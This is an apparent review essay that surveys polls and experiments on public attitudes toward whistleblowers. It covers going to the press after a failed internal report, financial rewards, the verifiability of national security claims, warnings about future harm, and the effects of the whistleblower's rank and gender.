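| When should a whistleblower be able to use a journalist, the media or the internet? | British adults (%) |
|---|---|
| As a first option, in any situation | 10 |
| Whenever there are specific reasons to do so | 34 |
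| Only as a last resort, if all else fails | 44 |
| Never | 5 |
| Don't know | 8 |

Bauer went to a newspaper first, for no stated reason. Only the 10 percent of poll respondents who accept the media as a first option in any situation would clearly have allowed that. The poll and the experiment are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear, even though the poll was about what whistleblowers should be able to do and the experiment was about what kind of person the whistleblower was. Australians gave similar answers in the same year. Muppala (2012), in *Whistleblowers at the Workplace Do Enjoy Support of 80 Pc of Australians*, reports that close to nine in ten accepted taking information to the media, either as a right or as a last resort.

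There are good reasons to expect that a failed internal report would improve people's opinion of someone who later goes to the press. One is that an employee who wants to hurt a company gains little by warning it first, because the company may fix the problem quietly or destroy the evidence. An earlier warning is a sign, then, that the employee wanted the wrongdoing to stop. In the terms of the German studies, the warning should make a wish to harm seem less likely and a wish to do the right thing more likely.

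Another reason is loyalty. An employee who reports internally gives the organization a chance to correct itself, as a loyal member arguably would. If managers then do nothing, they commit a second wrong, and some of the blame for the publicity may shift to them. The employee can then only go outside or let the wrongdoing continue.

Many people also doubt that the internal route works. In the University of Greenwich survey, 58 percent of those who belonged to an organization were confident that it would respond appropriately to wrongdoing they reported. Of all respondents, 51 percent thought official channels were the most effective way to stop serious wrongdoing, while 26 percent chose journalists or going directly to the public online. People with little faith in official channels may be easier to persuade that a whistleblower had to go to the press.

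The closest experimental evidence comes from accountants. In *Stuck between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Braun, Fisher and colleagues (2021) asked accounting professionals to evaluate a strong job candidate before and after learning how the candidate had once dealt with wrongdoing at work. In some versions, the candidate had reported it to a superior, who took no action. The accountants thought worse of a candidate who then dropped the matter than of one who went on to report it externally. They judged most harshly a candidate who had not reported the wrongdoing even internally.

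These accountants evidently thought that the candidate's duty continued after a report was ignored. Braun and colleagues call the quality these accountants valued "durable moral courage". But the accountants became less willing to recommend a strong candidate once they knew that the candidate had been a whistleblower. A recommendation to hire also differs from a character rating, since an employer may think a candidate is honest and still fear trouble. Accountants may also take reporting more seriously than most people do, because checking other people's figures is part of their job.

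The experiment leaves open the main question about the last resort, which is whether a failed internal report makes disclosure to the press more acceptable. It compared two people whose internal reports had both failed, one of whom stopped while the other reported outside the organization. To answer the question, researchers would have to compare two people who both went to the press, only one of whom had first reported internally. For example, half the readers could learn that Paul, the bookkeeper at the meat company, told its owner about the relabeled meat, waited three months and then called a newspaper. The other half would read that he called the newspaper straight away. In 2025 Brotzeller and colleagues still listed a study of external or public reports after failed internal ones as future research.

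The result of such a test is hard to predict. Readers who learn that the owner did nothing may conclude that the owner ignored a real danger, or that the owner looked into the complaint and found nothing wrong, in which case the earlier report would reduce their belief in Paul's claim. They might also think that he went to the newspaper because he resented being ignored, much as some people saw only bitterness in Near and Miceli's nuclear plant employee. A failed internal report probably helps the whistleblower most when readers can see that the organization had good evidence and no good reason for doing nothing.

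## Experiments on self-interest, rewards and personal cost

Dr. Bauer, the doctor in the German stories, had no grudge and stood to gain no reward for reporting the false billing, and the stories mentioned no harm to the doctor from speaking up. Real cases seldom lack all of these complications. Experiments suggest that people think worse of the motives of whistleblowers who had something to gain, but the experiments do not suggest that the public turns against whistleblowers who accept money. Much less is known about whether people give whistleblowers credit for personal sacrifice.

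### Self-interest and the word "whistleblower"

*Public Perceptions of Whistleblowing* (Heumann, Friedes and colleagues, 2016) combined a statewide opinion poll with a laboratory experiment. Participants in the experiment followed a story in several stages about an employee who protested against something at work. They said whether they supported the employee's actions and whether they considered the employee a whistleblower.

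The researchers randomly varied the employee's gender, the kind of conduct the employee objected to, and whether the job was in government or business. None of these significantly changed either answer, but self-interest made people less likely to classify the employee as a whistleblower. Richardson and McGlynn cite the study as evidence that people support altruistic whistleblowers more than selfish ones.

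Many people, then, seem to treat a good motive as part of what "whistleblower" means, although the standard definitions do not require one. They might instead call Paul, the bookkeeper who exposed the relabeled meat after losing a promotion, a disgruntled employee. This makes the polls harder to interpret, because someone who thought Snowden wanted fame could have rejected the word "whistle-blower" while being glad to see the documents.

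### How reward programs work

Some American laws offer whistleblowers a share of the money that the government recovers. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company, on the government's behalf, for defrauding the government. The person receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovered money if the Justice Department joins the case, and 25 to 30 percent after winning without it. A nurse whose lawsuit recovered $10 million in false hospital bills would get between $1.5 million and $3 million. When a tip leads to more than $1 million in penalties, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays the whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of them.

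British regulators rejected rewards for whistleblowers in 2014, arguing that there was no evidence that they bring in more or better reports. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) call this incorrect. They cite a study of corporate fraud by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in which employees exposed 41 percent of cases where the False Claims Act could offer a reward and 14 percent where it could not. Industries that sell to the government differ from others in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

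### A laboratory firm with a dishonest manager

Butler and colleagues worried that a reward might make the public see a whistleblower as a "greedy snitch" instead of a hero, and that employees who expected this might keep quiet. They tested this in an experiment with 471 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each session, six participants played members of the public and the rest formed firms of three. The members of each firm first worked as a team on tasks such as telling Klee's paintings from Kandinsky's, which gave them some loyalty to one another. The researchers then randomly made one member the manager and the other two employees.

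The employees earned money by solving sums, which also added to a fund for the firm. Half of the fund went to the manager and a quarter to each employee. The manager could double the fund by solving at least eight of twelve harder problems, or by choosing to "break the law", which took 2 units of the experiment's currency (worth $1) from every member of the public. The employees therefore also profited when the manager broke the law.

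Each employee decided in advance whether to report the manager for breaking the law. Reporting cost the employee 5 units and the manager 14, and the victims got nothing back. The researchers varied three things between sessions:

- **Reward.** Some employees received 10 units for reporting, so they ended up 5 units ahead instead of 5 behind.
- **Public judgment.** In some sessions, members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling, frowning or neutral face, and the employees knew this beforehand.
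- **Visible harm.** In some sessions, the public knew that the manager's offense cost them money. In others they knew only that managers could break the law.

| Condition | Willing to report without a reward (%) | Willing to report for a reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden harm, no public judgment | 19 | 59 |
| Hidden harm, public judgment | 9 | 40 |
| Visible harm, no public judgment | 23 | 21 |
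| Visible harm, public judgment | 18 | 57 |

On average, rewards raised willingness to report by about 36 percentage points when the harm was hidden and 21 points when it was visible. They made no difference when the harm was visible and the public could not respond. Butler and colleagues had not predicted this exception and could only speculate about its cause. Employees may have felt a stronger moral duty toward victims who knew about their loss, and the money may have displaced that duty.

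The prospect of public judgment lowered employees' willingness to blow the whistle by about 15 points when the harm was hidden and raised it by about 16 points when the harm was visible. Butler and colleagues infer that employees expected disapproval when the public did not know it had lost money, and approval when it did. The evidence that they expected approval is weaker, because the increase occurred only among employees who were offered a reward. Each of the eight groups had only 20 to 34 employees, so the pattern could have changed if a few of them had decided differently. In a draft of the same paper, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) also reported that only left-leaning participants reacted to the prospect of public judgment, but the 2020 version does not list this among its results.

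### What the public thought of paid whistleblowers

All those figures measure willingness to report. The faces that members of the public chose come closer to measuring how people judge a whistleblower.

| Condition | Smiling face (%) | Frowning face (%) | Neutral face or no message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden harm, no reward | 72 | 11 | 17 |
| Hidden harm, reward | 78 | 0 | 22 |
| Visible harm, no reward | 39 | 6 | 56 |
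| Visible harm, reward | 63 | 0 | 38 |

Nobody sent a frowning face to a paid whistleblower. When the harm was visible, paid whistleblowers received more smiles than unpaid ones, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Butler and colleagues suggest that people see a reward as a sign that reporting is the right thing to do. Only 78 people chose faces, so it is safer to conclude that payment did not provoke the hostility the researchers had thought possible.

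The employees seem to have misread the public. They were less willing to face the public's judgment when the harm was hidden, which is when the public approved most. Perhaps people who knew they could lose money blamed the whistleblower as a member of the firm, or used the faces to vent their annoyance. If they were venting, the faces are a poor measure of what they thought of the whistleblower. An employee's report took effect in only 3 of the 103 firms, so most of the faces must have been responses to reports that never happened.

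Butler and colleagues also asked all the participants about four real cases. Participants found whistleblowing most acceptable in the case of Tenet, a health care company, and least acceptable in the case of Enron, an energy company that had manipulated its reported earnings. Whistleblowers could receive money in the Tenet case but not in the Enron case, but the cases differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of payment. The visibility of the harm is also debatable, since Butler and colleagues call it clearly visible in Snowden's case but elsewhere describe it as diffuse and hard to quantify.

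### Working with a paid whistleblower

Colleagues may react less generously than the public. In *Who Gets Stitches?*, Sommerfeldt (2021) asked 227 American business students to imagine installing sprinklers for a landscaping company with three co-workers. One co-worker committed misconduct, another reported it to management, and the company removed the offender from the team. The third knew nothing about it. The company had asked all its employees to report misconduct, and in some versions of the scenario it paid $300 for doing so. Some participants knew which co-worker was the whistleblower, while others knew only that one of them was.

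The participants then divided the 30 remaining hours of the job between working with Kevin, working with John and working alone.

| What participants knew | Hours with Kevin, the whistleblower | Hours with John |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin reported, no reward | 9.3 | 12.3 |
| Kevin reported, $300 reward | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| Someone reported, no reward | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Someone reported, $300 reward | 10.4 | 10.4 |

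Participants avoided Kevin somewhat even when he received nothing, and more when he received $300. The reward also raised his average selfishness rating from 5.1 to 6.3 on an 11-point scale. Sommerfeldt concludes that perceived selfishness fully explains why the reward made people avoid him, but estimates that it accounts for only about 0.8 of the 1.5 hours Kevin lost, so other factors may also have contributed. The reward changed how participants saw Kevin but not how serious they thought David's misconduct was.

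When the company kept the whistleblower's name secret, the reward no longer mattered, but people became less willing to work with John. If this holds outside the laboratory, it favors programs that protect a whistleblower's identity, such as the SEC's, over the False Claims Act, which requires a lawsuit. However, secrecy would also put the whole team under a milder suspicion.

Research on other good deeds supports the idea that payment makes people look selfish. Among the studies Sommerfeldt reviews, Carlson and Zaki found that people who received a reward for acts such as donating blood seemed more selfish than those who received none. Newman and Cain found that someone who benefited both a charity and himself seemed less moral than someone who benefited only himself. By that logic, people might judge a whistleblower who earns $1 million for exposing a fraud more harshly than a banker who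 earns the same amount from ordinary trading.

The apparent conflict between Sommerfeldt's results and those of Butler and colleagues may be partly due to differences in the questions participants answered. Someone can think Kevin selfish, prefer to work with John, and still be glad that Kevin reported David. The two experiments also presented the money differently. In the laboratory firm, everyone knew that reporting cost the employee 5 units, so half of the reward covered that cost. In Kevin's case, participants knew of no cost to him, so the $300 looked like pure profit.

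### Grudges, dismissals and fame

Whistleblowers may want things other than money. In a series of studies on accusations in general, Kennedy and Schweitzer (2020), in *Building trust by tearing others down*, found that people trusted an accuser more than someone who had accused nobody, provided they thought the accuser wanted to defend moral norms. The accusation also lowered trust in the person accused. Observers who suspect a grudge or a wish for fame have another explanation for the accusation, so they would probably not give the accuser this extra trust, though their trust in the accused might not recover.

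This is an inference from research on motives in general, and it may not apply equally to every suspected motive. A desire for fame is especially hard to judge, because a whistleblower who goes to the press becomes known whether or not they wanted to. Observers who already dislike the disclosure can easily assume that fame was the aim.

The effect of a dismissal on how people see a whistleblower should depend on when it happened. If the meat company fires Paul before he calls a newspaper, the dismissal looks like a reason for revenge, but if it fires him for calling, the dismissal looks like a sacrifice. An employer who knows that a report is coming therefore has an incentive to dismiss the employee first. Observers who read only that a "former employee" has made an accusation cannot tell whether the dismissal or the report came first.

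### Does sacrifice earn admiration or belief?

Atkinson and colleagues point out that whistleblowers who take personal risks to protect others meet common criteria for a hero, but they do not test whether people admire a whistleblower more for losing more. The laboratory firm experiment provides a small test, although the researchers did not design it for this purpose. An unpaid whistleblower gave up $2.50 to punish the manager, while a paid one ended up $2.50 ahead. Across the two conditions, 56 percent sent a smile to an unpaid whistleblower and 69 percent to a paid one, the opposite of what we would expect if people admired the sacrifice. This is only weak evidence against admiration for sacrifice in general, because losing $2.50 is hardly comparable to losing a career.

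Personal sacrifice should arguably make a whistleblower's claim more believable. A liar has little reason to give up a salary for a false story, so a whistleblower who gives one up is probably sincere. In *National Security Whistleblowing*, Joseph (2018) extends this reasoning to legal punishment and argues that punishment can encourage honest reports where claims are hard to verify.

But a sincere whistleblower can still be wrong. Paul saw the labels himself, so if his story is false he is probably lying, and his willingness to lose his job counts strongly in his favor. An engineer who sincerely predicts that a bridge will fail, however, may have miscalculated. The engineer's resignation should make people more confident that the warning is honest, but it is much weaker evidence that the bridge will fail.

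The same distinction applies to payment. A reward gives people a reason to lie, but it cannot make a genuine document false. Research on criminal trials offers a rough comparison. In *Secondary confessions*, Maeder and Pica had mock jurors read a murder trial transcript in which a jailhouse informant testified about a confession. Depending on the version, the informant received no sentence reduction or a small, medium or large one. The paper's subtitle refers to the "influence (or lack thereof)" of the size of the incentive, which suggests that it had little influence on jurors. However, jurors may distrust every jailhouse informant, and whistleblowers do not start with that reputation.

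### Taint or compensation

Opponents of rewards argue that money taints whistleblowers' motives and the public's view of whistleblowers. Sommerfeldt describes an experiment by Berger, Perreault and Wainberg in which potential whistleblowers who heard of a reward, but faced a fraud too small to qualify for it, were less likely to report than those who had never heard of the reward. The mention of money apparently made them question their own moral reasons for reporting.

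Supporters reply that a reward replaces what the whistleblower lost. *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, which draws on a survey of 92 whistleblowers, lists reduced earnings, expenses and time among the costs of speaking up. An accountant who earns $100,000 a year, is dismissed at 45 and never works again would lose $2 million in pay by 65. An award of $1.5 million would not cover that loss.

The data support opponents of rewards in their claim that payment makes a whistleblower look more selfish, but not in their stronger claim that the public will therefore condemn the whistleblower or reject the report. Rewards also clearly increase reporting in most experiments. In one by Stikeleather, which Sommerfeldt also reviews, rewards raised the share of employees who reported misconduct from 41 to 95 percent.

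The compensation argument seems likely to persuade people only if they know what the whistleblower lost. The contrast between the laboratory firm and the landscaping company suggests this, but the two experiments differ too much to confirm it. A direct test would describe the same award to everyone and mention the lost salary to only half. It would also need much larger sums, since people who accept a $5 reward in a game may feel differently about $3 million.

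The timing of a large award could weaken its effect on whether people believe the whistleblower. Government programs pay only after a successful case or a settlement, so by the time the public reads about the money, there is usually strong evidence that the whistleblower was right. Just after an accusation, skeptics can cite the possible reward as a motive, and there is no verdict yet to support the whistleblower.

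## Experiments on severity, proof and harm that has not happened yet

Before a court or regulator has ruled on an accusation, people have to judge it by how serious it sounds and how well the whistleblower can support it. Experiments show that seriousness affects public support. Researchers have theorized about the effect of proof more than they have tested it, and no experiment seems to compare a warning about future harm with a disclosure of past wrongdoing.

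### Severity and the cost of silence

Researchers placed several experiments in a nationally representative survey about government employees who expose wrongdoing. They varied the severity of the wrongdoing and the drawbacks and benefits of reporting it. Respondents generally supported exposing wrongdoing, but how strongly depended on all of these factors. They gave relatively little support to reporting some kinds of sexual harassment, such as a supervisor putting their hands on an employee's lower back.

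The survey measured approval of the act, not opinions of the employee. It is also unclear why the hands on the back mattered less to respondents. They may have thought the touching was minor or doubted that it was harassment. These reactions are hard to separate because serious wrongdoing is usually also clear. Stealing $1 million from a city budget plainly breaks a rule, while a touch on the back could be a clumsy habit.

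The report's benefits and drawbacks affected respondents' support, even though they had no personal stake in it. They apparently considered whether speaking up was worth it as well as whether it was right.

Reading about consequences can also affect people's own willingness to report. Novaro (2023) tested this in *The power of framing* with 716 Italian civil servants. Four groups first read about good or bad consequences, either for their own psychological health or for taxes and the economy, and a fifth group read about neither. All five groups then imagined bosses who often spent the morning at a bar with friends instead of working. According to the Brechner Center's *Study* (2025), only the reminder that silence costs taxpayers money made civil servants more willing to report.

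Novaro started from prospect theory, which holds that people care more about a loss than about an equal gain. The result only partly supports this. The message about harm to the civil servants' own health had no such effect, so the loss apparently had to fall on the public.

### When outsiders cannot check the claim

A food inspector can check Paul the bookkeeper's claim about the labels by visiting the meat company, but nobody outside an intelligence agency can check a claim about a secret program. Joseph, Poznansky and Spaniel (2019) argue in *National Security Whistleblower Reform is a Sticky Wicket* that this difference explains why Congress has, since 1978, protected many public employees who report to an independent outside authority, but not those who work in national security. A 1998 law on whistleblower protection in the intelligence agencies gave their employees no legal remedy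 for retaliation. A 2012 presidential directive let them appeal to a panel of inspectors general, but the head of the agency could review the panel's decision.

Joseph and colleagues think the main obstacle to protecting national security whistleblowers is the difficulty of verifying their allegations. They find the danger of disclosures to national security an unsatisfying explanation, because Congress and the public still want to hear about abuses of power. To check an allegation, investigators would need all the relevant information, so the executive branch would have to reveal secrets to Congress whenever someone complained. Congress has been reluctant to force it to do so. If Congress protected these whistleblowers anyway, it would also protect people who made false claims, and nobody could tell who was honest. Rewards have the same defect, since a government cannot pay only for true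 reports if it cannot find out which are true.

Punishing everyone who speaks could separate honest people from liars, as long as the honest people care more about being heard. Joseph derives this from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead people to reveal what they know.

Suppose two officials could each tell a newspaper that their agency spies on judges. Anna has seen the program, while Ben would be making it up to become famous. Each values the attention at 3 units, and Anna also values stopping the program at 7, so speaking is worth 10 to her and 3 to Ben. Both know what punishment they are certain to receive if they speak, and each speaks only if the benefit outweighs it.

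| Rule | Anna's net gain | Ben's net gain | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or punishment | 10 | 3 | Both |
| Reward of 5 for anyone who speaks | 15 | 8 | Both |
| Punishment of 5 for anyone who speaks | 5 | −2 | Anna |
| Punishment of 12 for anyone who speaks | −2 | −9 | Nobody |
| Claim can be checked: reward of 5 if true, punishment of 5 if false | 15 | −2 | Anna |

If there are as many Bens as Annas, half of all disclosures are false when speaking goes unpunished. With a punishment of 5, the public can believe anyone who comes forward. This works only for punishments between 3 and 10, because Ben would also speak if the punishment were smaller and Anna would stay silent if it were larger. It is also clearly worse than checking the claim, which lets the government reward Anna instead of punishing her. Joseph and colleagues likewise favor investigating and rewarding whistleblowers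 wherever claims can feasibly be verified.

The argument fails if Ben wants to speak more than Anna does. Suppose he hates the president so much that a damaging story is worth 15 to him. No punishment that Anna would accept will stop Ben, and a punishment of 12 would stop her but not him. Heavy punishment would then make disclosures less credible. This could plausibly happen in a bitter political dispute.

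It also fails if Ben thinks he might escape punishment by staying anonymous or fleeing abroad. If he has an even chance of escaping, a punishment of 5 averages only 2.5, so he speaks. Honest officials also differ in how much they care. One who values exposing a smaller abuse at 4 will keep quiet when the punishment is 5. Joseph and colleagues accept that some abuses probably go unreported for this reason.

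Punishment also does not remove honest mistakes. If a third of the Annas have misread a document, then with a punishment of 5 every whistleblower is sincere, but only two thirds of them are right.

Joseph planned a survey experiment to find out whether the public reasons in this way. The plan, registered in December 2018, was to recruit 300 Americans through Mechanical Turk and divide them into three groups:

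- One group would read that whistleblowers could face life in prison. Its examples were Lawrence Franklin, sentenced to 12 years for leaking information about Iran policy to a lobbying group, and Jeffrey Sterling, sentenced to three and a half years for leaking a secret operation against Iran's nuclear program.
- Another would read that whistleblowers are very hard to prosecute. Its examples were Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and saw a judge dismiss the case, and Thomas Drake, an NSA whistleblower against whom prosecutors dropped felony charges.
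- A control group would read about whistleblowers but not about what happened to them.

Everyone would then estimate what percentage of whistleblowers tell the truth. Joseph predicted that the group that read about prison would give higher estimates and be more likely to believe that some abuses never come to light.

The registration contains no results. Results that matched the prediction would still be hard to interpret, because the examples differ in more than punishment. Readers may trust Ellsberg because he exposed a government's secrets about a war, and distrust Franklin because he helped a lobbying group. They may also take dropped charges as a sign that the whistleblower was right. Both reactions would work against Joseph's prediction, so a null result would not refute the theory.

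Claims about secret matters can sometimes be checked. Snowden brought the NSA's own documents, so journalists did not have to rely on his sincerity, and a federal judge later held that one of the major programs violated the Constitution. In 2019 an intelligence official complained about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, and Trump then released a memorandum of the call. Joseph and colleagues consider the release harmful as well as beneficial, because foreign leaders may now be less candid with American presidents.

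Cato Unbound's *The Role of Whistleblowers and the Importance of "Going Public"* (2019) points to another obstacle, the incentive that members of congressional oversight committees may have to ignore wrongdoing. Giving those committees more secrets would not solve that problem. Publication might, but only if the whistleblower can publish evidence, not just an accusation.

### Protection without proof

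*Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment that supports the worry that easy protection attracts false reports. In the experiment, an employer could break the rules, an employee could report it, and a prosecutor could investigate. Employers did better by dismissing unproductive employees, so these employees had a reason to invent an accusation if it would save their jobs.

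The researchers compared several rules for protecting employees from dismissal. The most lenient protected any employee who made a report. The strictest protected the employee only if the prosecutor investigated and the employer had broken the rules.

The lenient rule produced more true reports and more false ones, and false reports were an even bigger problem than the researchers' theory had predicted. Prosecutors responded less to reports because a report was now weaker evidence of misconduct. As a result, employers behaved no better than when employees had no protection. The strict rule led to far fewer false reports. Under this rule, prosecutors missed less misconduct and opened fewer needless investigations, and employers broke the rules less often.

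This is evidence about belief, but it comes from prosecutors in a game, not from the public. The lenient rule was also more generous than most real laws because it protected even deliberate liars. Mechtenberg and colleagues compare it to American and British law, but those laws require good faith or a reasonable belief. Outside the game, the US agency that handles many requests for whistleblower protection dismissed half of the cases it completed in 2016, but that figure is hard to interpret because a dismissed case may be honest but weak.

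Requiring proof also harms some whistleblowers who are right. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention a German nurse, Heinisch, who correctly reported fraud by her employer and lost her job. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights took her side. A rule like the strict one in the experiment would offer no protection to someone who warns of a disaster that has not happened, because there is no misconduct yet to confirm.

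### Warnings about the future

A prospective warning usually concerns harm that has no victim yet. Often no rule has clearly been broken and no document can settle the matter, so people's opinion of the whistleblower may depend on what happens later. Some warnings, however, lack a victim but still involve a clear violation. Lead paint on a toy may not have poisoned any child, but it breaks a safety rule and a laboratory can test for it. Paul's expired meat may not have made anyone ill. In both cases the wrongdoing is already complete, so observers can judge the report much as they would judge a report of fraud. An engineer who predicts that a lawfully built bridge will collapse has a much harder case to make.

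A warning probably lacks some of its strongest potential supporters when no one has been harmed yet. In a laboratory experiment, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that insiders harmed by misconduct were more likely to report it than those who were unaffected or profited from it. The people who will be on a bridge when it falls do not know who they are, so they do not have this reason to speak up. This evidence is indirect because it concerns reporting, not how people judge someone else's report. Victims also do not always reward a whistleblower. In Butler and colleagues' laboratory firm, people sent fewer smiles when they knew about their loss.

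The law is often unclear even after the event. Janice Bellace, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton that most people who notice apparent wrongdoing do not know which law applies. With a new danger, there may be no applicable law. In that case, a journalist following the standard the Associated Press used for Snowden could not call the engineer a whistle-blower.

Warnings of future harm also have difficulty passing some philosophical tests of justified disclosure. *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?*, a chapter of Rahul Sagar's book *Secrets and Leaks*, allows an official to disclose classified information that "clearly reveals wrongdoing" and an immediate, serious threat to the public interest. The official must also try to limit the damage to national security and give their name. Someone who foresees a disaster in ten years may meet these last two conditions but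 will struggle to show clear wrongdoing and an immediate threat.

Documents can help prove part of a warning. A memo in which the bridge's designers estimate a high risk of collapse proves that they made the estimate, but not that it is correct. If the company hid the memo from a safety regulator, however, the concealment has already happened and the memo can help prove it. The engineer can then accuse the company of concealment as well as predict a collapse, and people can believe the accusation while remaining unsure whether the bridge will collapse.

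It is unknown how much any of this changes opinions of the whistleblower. In the experiments with the German hospital, the landscaping company and the laboratory firm, the misconduct had already happened or the employee was deciding what to do if it did. None of them compared such misconduct with a danger that might never occur.

Research on outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what the person knew at the time, gives some indirect guidance. In a 1988 study, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions to students, including a physician's choice to perform a risky heart operation. Students rated the same decision as better when the patient survived than when the patient died. If people judge warnings the same way, they will think less of an engineer who warned that a bridge was unsafe the longer the bridge stands, and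 they will probably blame an engineer who kept quiet only if the bridge collapses.

This would be unfair to many people who are right about the risk. Suppose 100 engineers each warn about a different bridge, and each bridge has a 10 percent chance of collapsing. If the owners ignore all the warnings, about 10 bridges fall and about 90 engineers look like alarmists. If the owners reinforce every bridge and none falls, all 100 engineers may look like alarmists, although some have prevented a disaster.

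Apparent false alarms could also make people less willing to believe the next warning, much as prosecutors in Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment responded less to reports once false ones became common. The comparison is loose, because the employees who made those false reports were lying and the engineers are not. But someone who hears only that a predicted collapse never came cannot easily tell whether the engineer lied or was right about the odds. If the engineer gives the odds from the start, the warning is not disproved when the bridge stays up.

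## Studies of the whistleblower's rank, gender and expertise

In experiments, people are less hostile to senior objectors than to junior ones. They also act less readily on a woman's report of abuse than on a man's, but supporting evidence closes this gap. Researchers have barely tested whether technical knowledge or closeness to the events makes a whistleblower more believable.

### Senior and junior objectors

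Seniority could improve or worsen the public's opinion of a whistleblower. A vice president probably knows more than a junior analyst about what the company decided, but may also share the blame for it. The analyst may seem braver, but also too far from the decisions to understand them.

Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) tested how a moral objector's rank affects how much others like or punish them. Moral objection means taking a principled stand against a practice one considers wrong. It is broader than whistleblowing because an objector may speak only to teammates who have no power to stop the practice.

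In the first experiment, 239 full-time workers recalled a time when they did nothing about a co-worker's unethical act. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to describe another colleague, either senior or junior, who had taken a stand against it or gone along with it.

In the second study, 186 online workers chose a hotel manager from three candidates: a white man, a Black man and a white woman. The profiles made the white man look best and fitted stereotypes about the other two. The workers then read about a supposed earlier participant who had either picked the white man or refused to choose because the task was biased.

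In the third study, 134 students believed they were advising a furnishings company on whether to sell handmade rugs, which child laborers often make. A fictitious teammate, either the team's leader or an ordinary member, did the work or refused on moral grounds.

| What participants rated | Junior, went along | Junior, objected | Senior, went along | Senior, objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, from 1 to 7 (workers' memories) | 4.63 | 4.10 | 4.00 | 4.43 |
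| Warmth, from 1 to 7 (hotel task) | 5.06 | 3.16 | 4.75 | 3.62 |
| Warmth, from 1 to 7 (rug task) | 5.56 | 3.82 | 5.61 | 4.70 |
| Hostility of written feedback, from 1 to 5 (rug task) | 1.47 | 3.48 | 2.06 | 2.60 |

Objecting lowered junior people's warmth ratings more than senior people's in both tasks, and in the workers' memories it raised senior people's ratings. The students rated the leader who objected about 0.8 standard deviations warmer than the ordinary member who did. In the hotel and rug tasks, objecting also made participants more willing, by their own account, to punish a junior person, for instance by bullying or unfriendliness, but it did not significantly increase their willingness to punish a senior one. Few participants wanted to punish anyone, however, and the average was about 1.6 on a seven-point scale in both experiments.

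The evidence from participants' memories is the weakest. The loss of warmth for junior objectors was borderline significant, and it shrank to 0.25 points, which was not statistically significant, when the researchers did not adjust for how well the participant had previously got on with the colleague. In the other two experiments, the objector also refused to do assigned work. The students were competing for a $50 prize, so some of their hostility may have been annoyance at a teammate who had let them down.

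Wellman and colleagues propose that people expect those with authority to deal with wrongdoing, and think a junior employee who does so is overstepping. Their first experiment supports this. Participants thought it more appropriate to a senior colleague's position to object than to go along, and they rated senior colleagues who had gone along as the least warm. If people hold senior staff responsible for stopping wrongdoing, an executive who speaks up after years of silence may get less credit than these averages suggest.

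Participants in all three experiments had gone along with the practice themselves, so the objector was implicitly criticizing them. Newspaper readers usually have no such reason to resent a whistleblower. The participants also knew about the practice already, so the results cannot show whether a senior person is more believable than a junior one.

### Women's and men's reports of abuse

*Reject or Protect?*, by Kundro, Tedder-King and colleagues, mainly examines whether people believe reports of abusive behavior at work, such as shouting, insults and malicious rumors. It draws on two bodies of research that seem to conflict. In one, people ignore women who report abuse or suspect them of exaggerating. In the other, people more readily see women than men as victims, and courts punish offenders who harmed women at least as severely as those who harmed men. Because the second body of research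 mostly treats the abuse as an established fact, the researchers predicted that women would be at a disadvantage only when a report had little evidence behind it.

In two experiments with 493 adults each, participants heard a voice message about an offensive teammate in an earlier study. The researchers used AI to produce the message in a man's voice ("Michael") and a woman's ("Sabrina"), with the same words, tone and speed. Participants then rated the case's priority, believing the rating would affect whether the teammate faced sanctions. In one experiment, a witness either confirmed the story or did not reply. In the other, the chat log either contained the abuse or had expired.

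Two further experiments, with 450 and 1,000 adults, used written stories about four kinds of abuse. Participants estimated how likely the people who received the report were to take it seriously.

| Source of evidence | Woman's report, no evidence | Man's report, no evidence | Woman's report, with evidence | Man's report, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness (voice message) | 3.49 | 3.76 | 4.25 | 4.12 |
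| Chat log (voice message) | 3.23 | 3.48 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| Several colleagues (written stories) | 2.57 | 2.90 | 3.51 | 3.45 |
| Video (written stories) | 2.48 | 2.94 | 3.70 | 3.57 |

Scores are out of 5, and higher scores mean more action. Without evidence, the woman's report scored lower than the man's in every experiment, by between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation in the two with voice messages. With evidence, the woman's report scored slightly higher each time, but the difference was never significant. Evidence mattered much more than gender, raising the score of the woman's report by 0.8 to 1.2 points.

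The witness and the chat log confirmed the story but also revealed that the teammate had threatened to invent an accusation of cheating, so participants in those versions knew of a worse offense as well as having better proof. The written stories avoid this problem and show the same pattern, but participants were predicting other people's reactions. Someone who would believe a woman but expects managers not to would have given her a low score.

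In the largest experiment, participants also rated the reporter's credibility. Lower credibility accounted for an estimated 0.32 points of the 0.46-point gap between women and men who reported without evidence. This is the most direct sign that the gap comes from disbelief, although the measures of credibility and expected action may partly reflect the same attitude.

Kundro, Tedder-King and colleagues also analyzed a 2016 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board. Among 2,469 federal employees who had reported abuse, an estimated 23 percent of women and 27 percent of men said someone had taken action against the offender. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the kind of abuse and the reporter's age, length of service and race, which itself made no significant difference. Women may still have reported incidents that were harder to prove, and the survey recorded only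 the reporters' own accounts of what happened next.

These results may not apply to a woman who reports falsified accounts or a dangerous product, because the reporter was the victim in all four experiments, and stereotypes about women exaggerating mistreatment matter most in that situation. Heumann and colleagues found no significant effect of an employee's gender, but they measured support and use of the word "whistleblower" rather than action on an uncertain report, so both sets of findings may be right. Fewer experiments have tested ordinary news readers, though *Examining Audience Trust of Official Source and Whistleblower Information Disclosure* did vary the source's gender.

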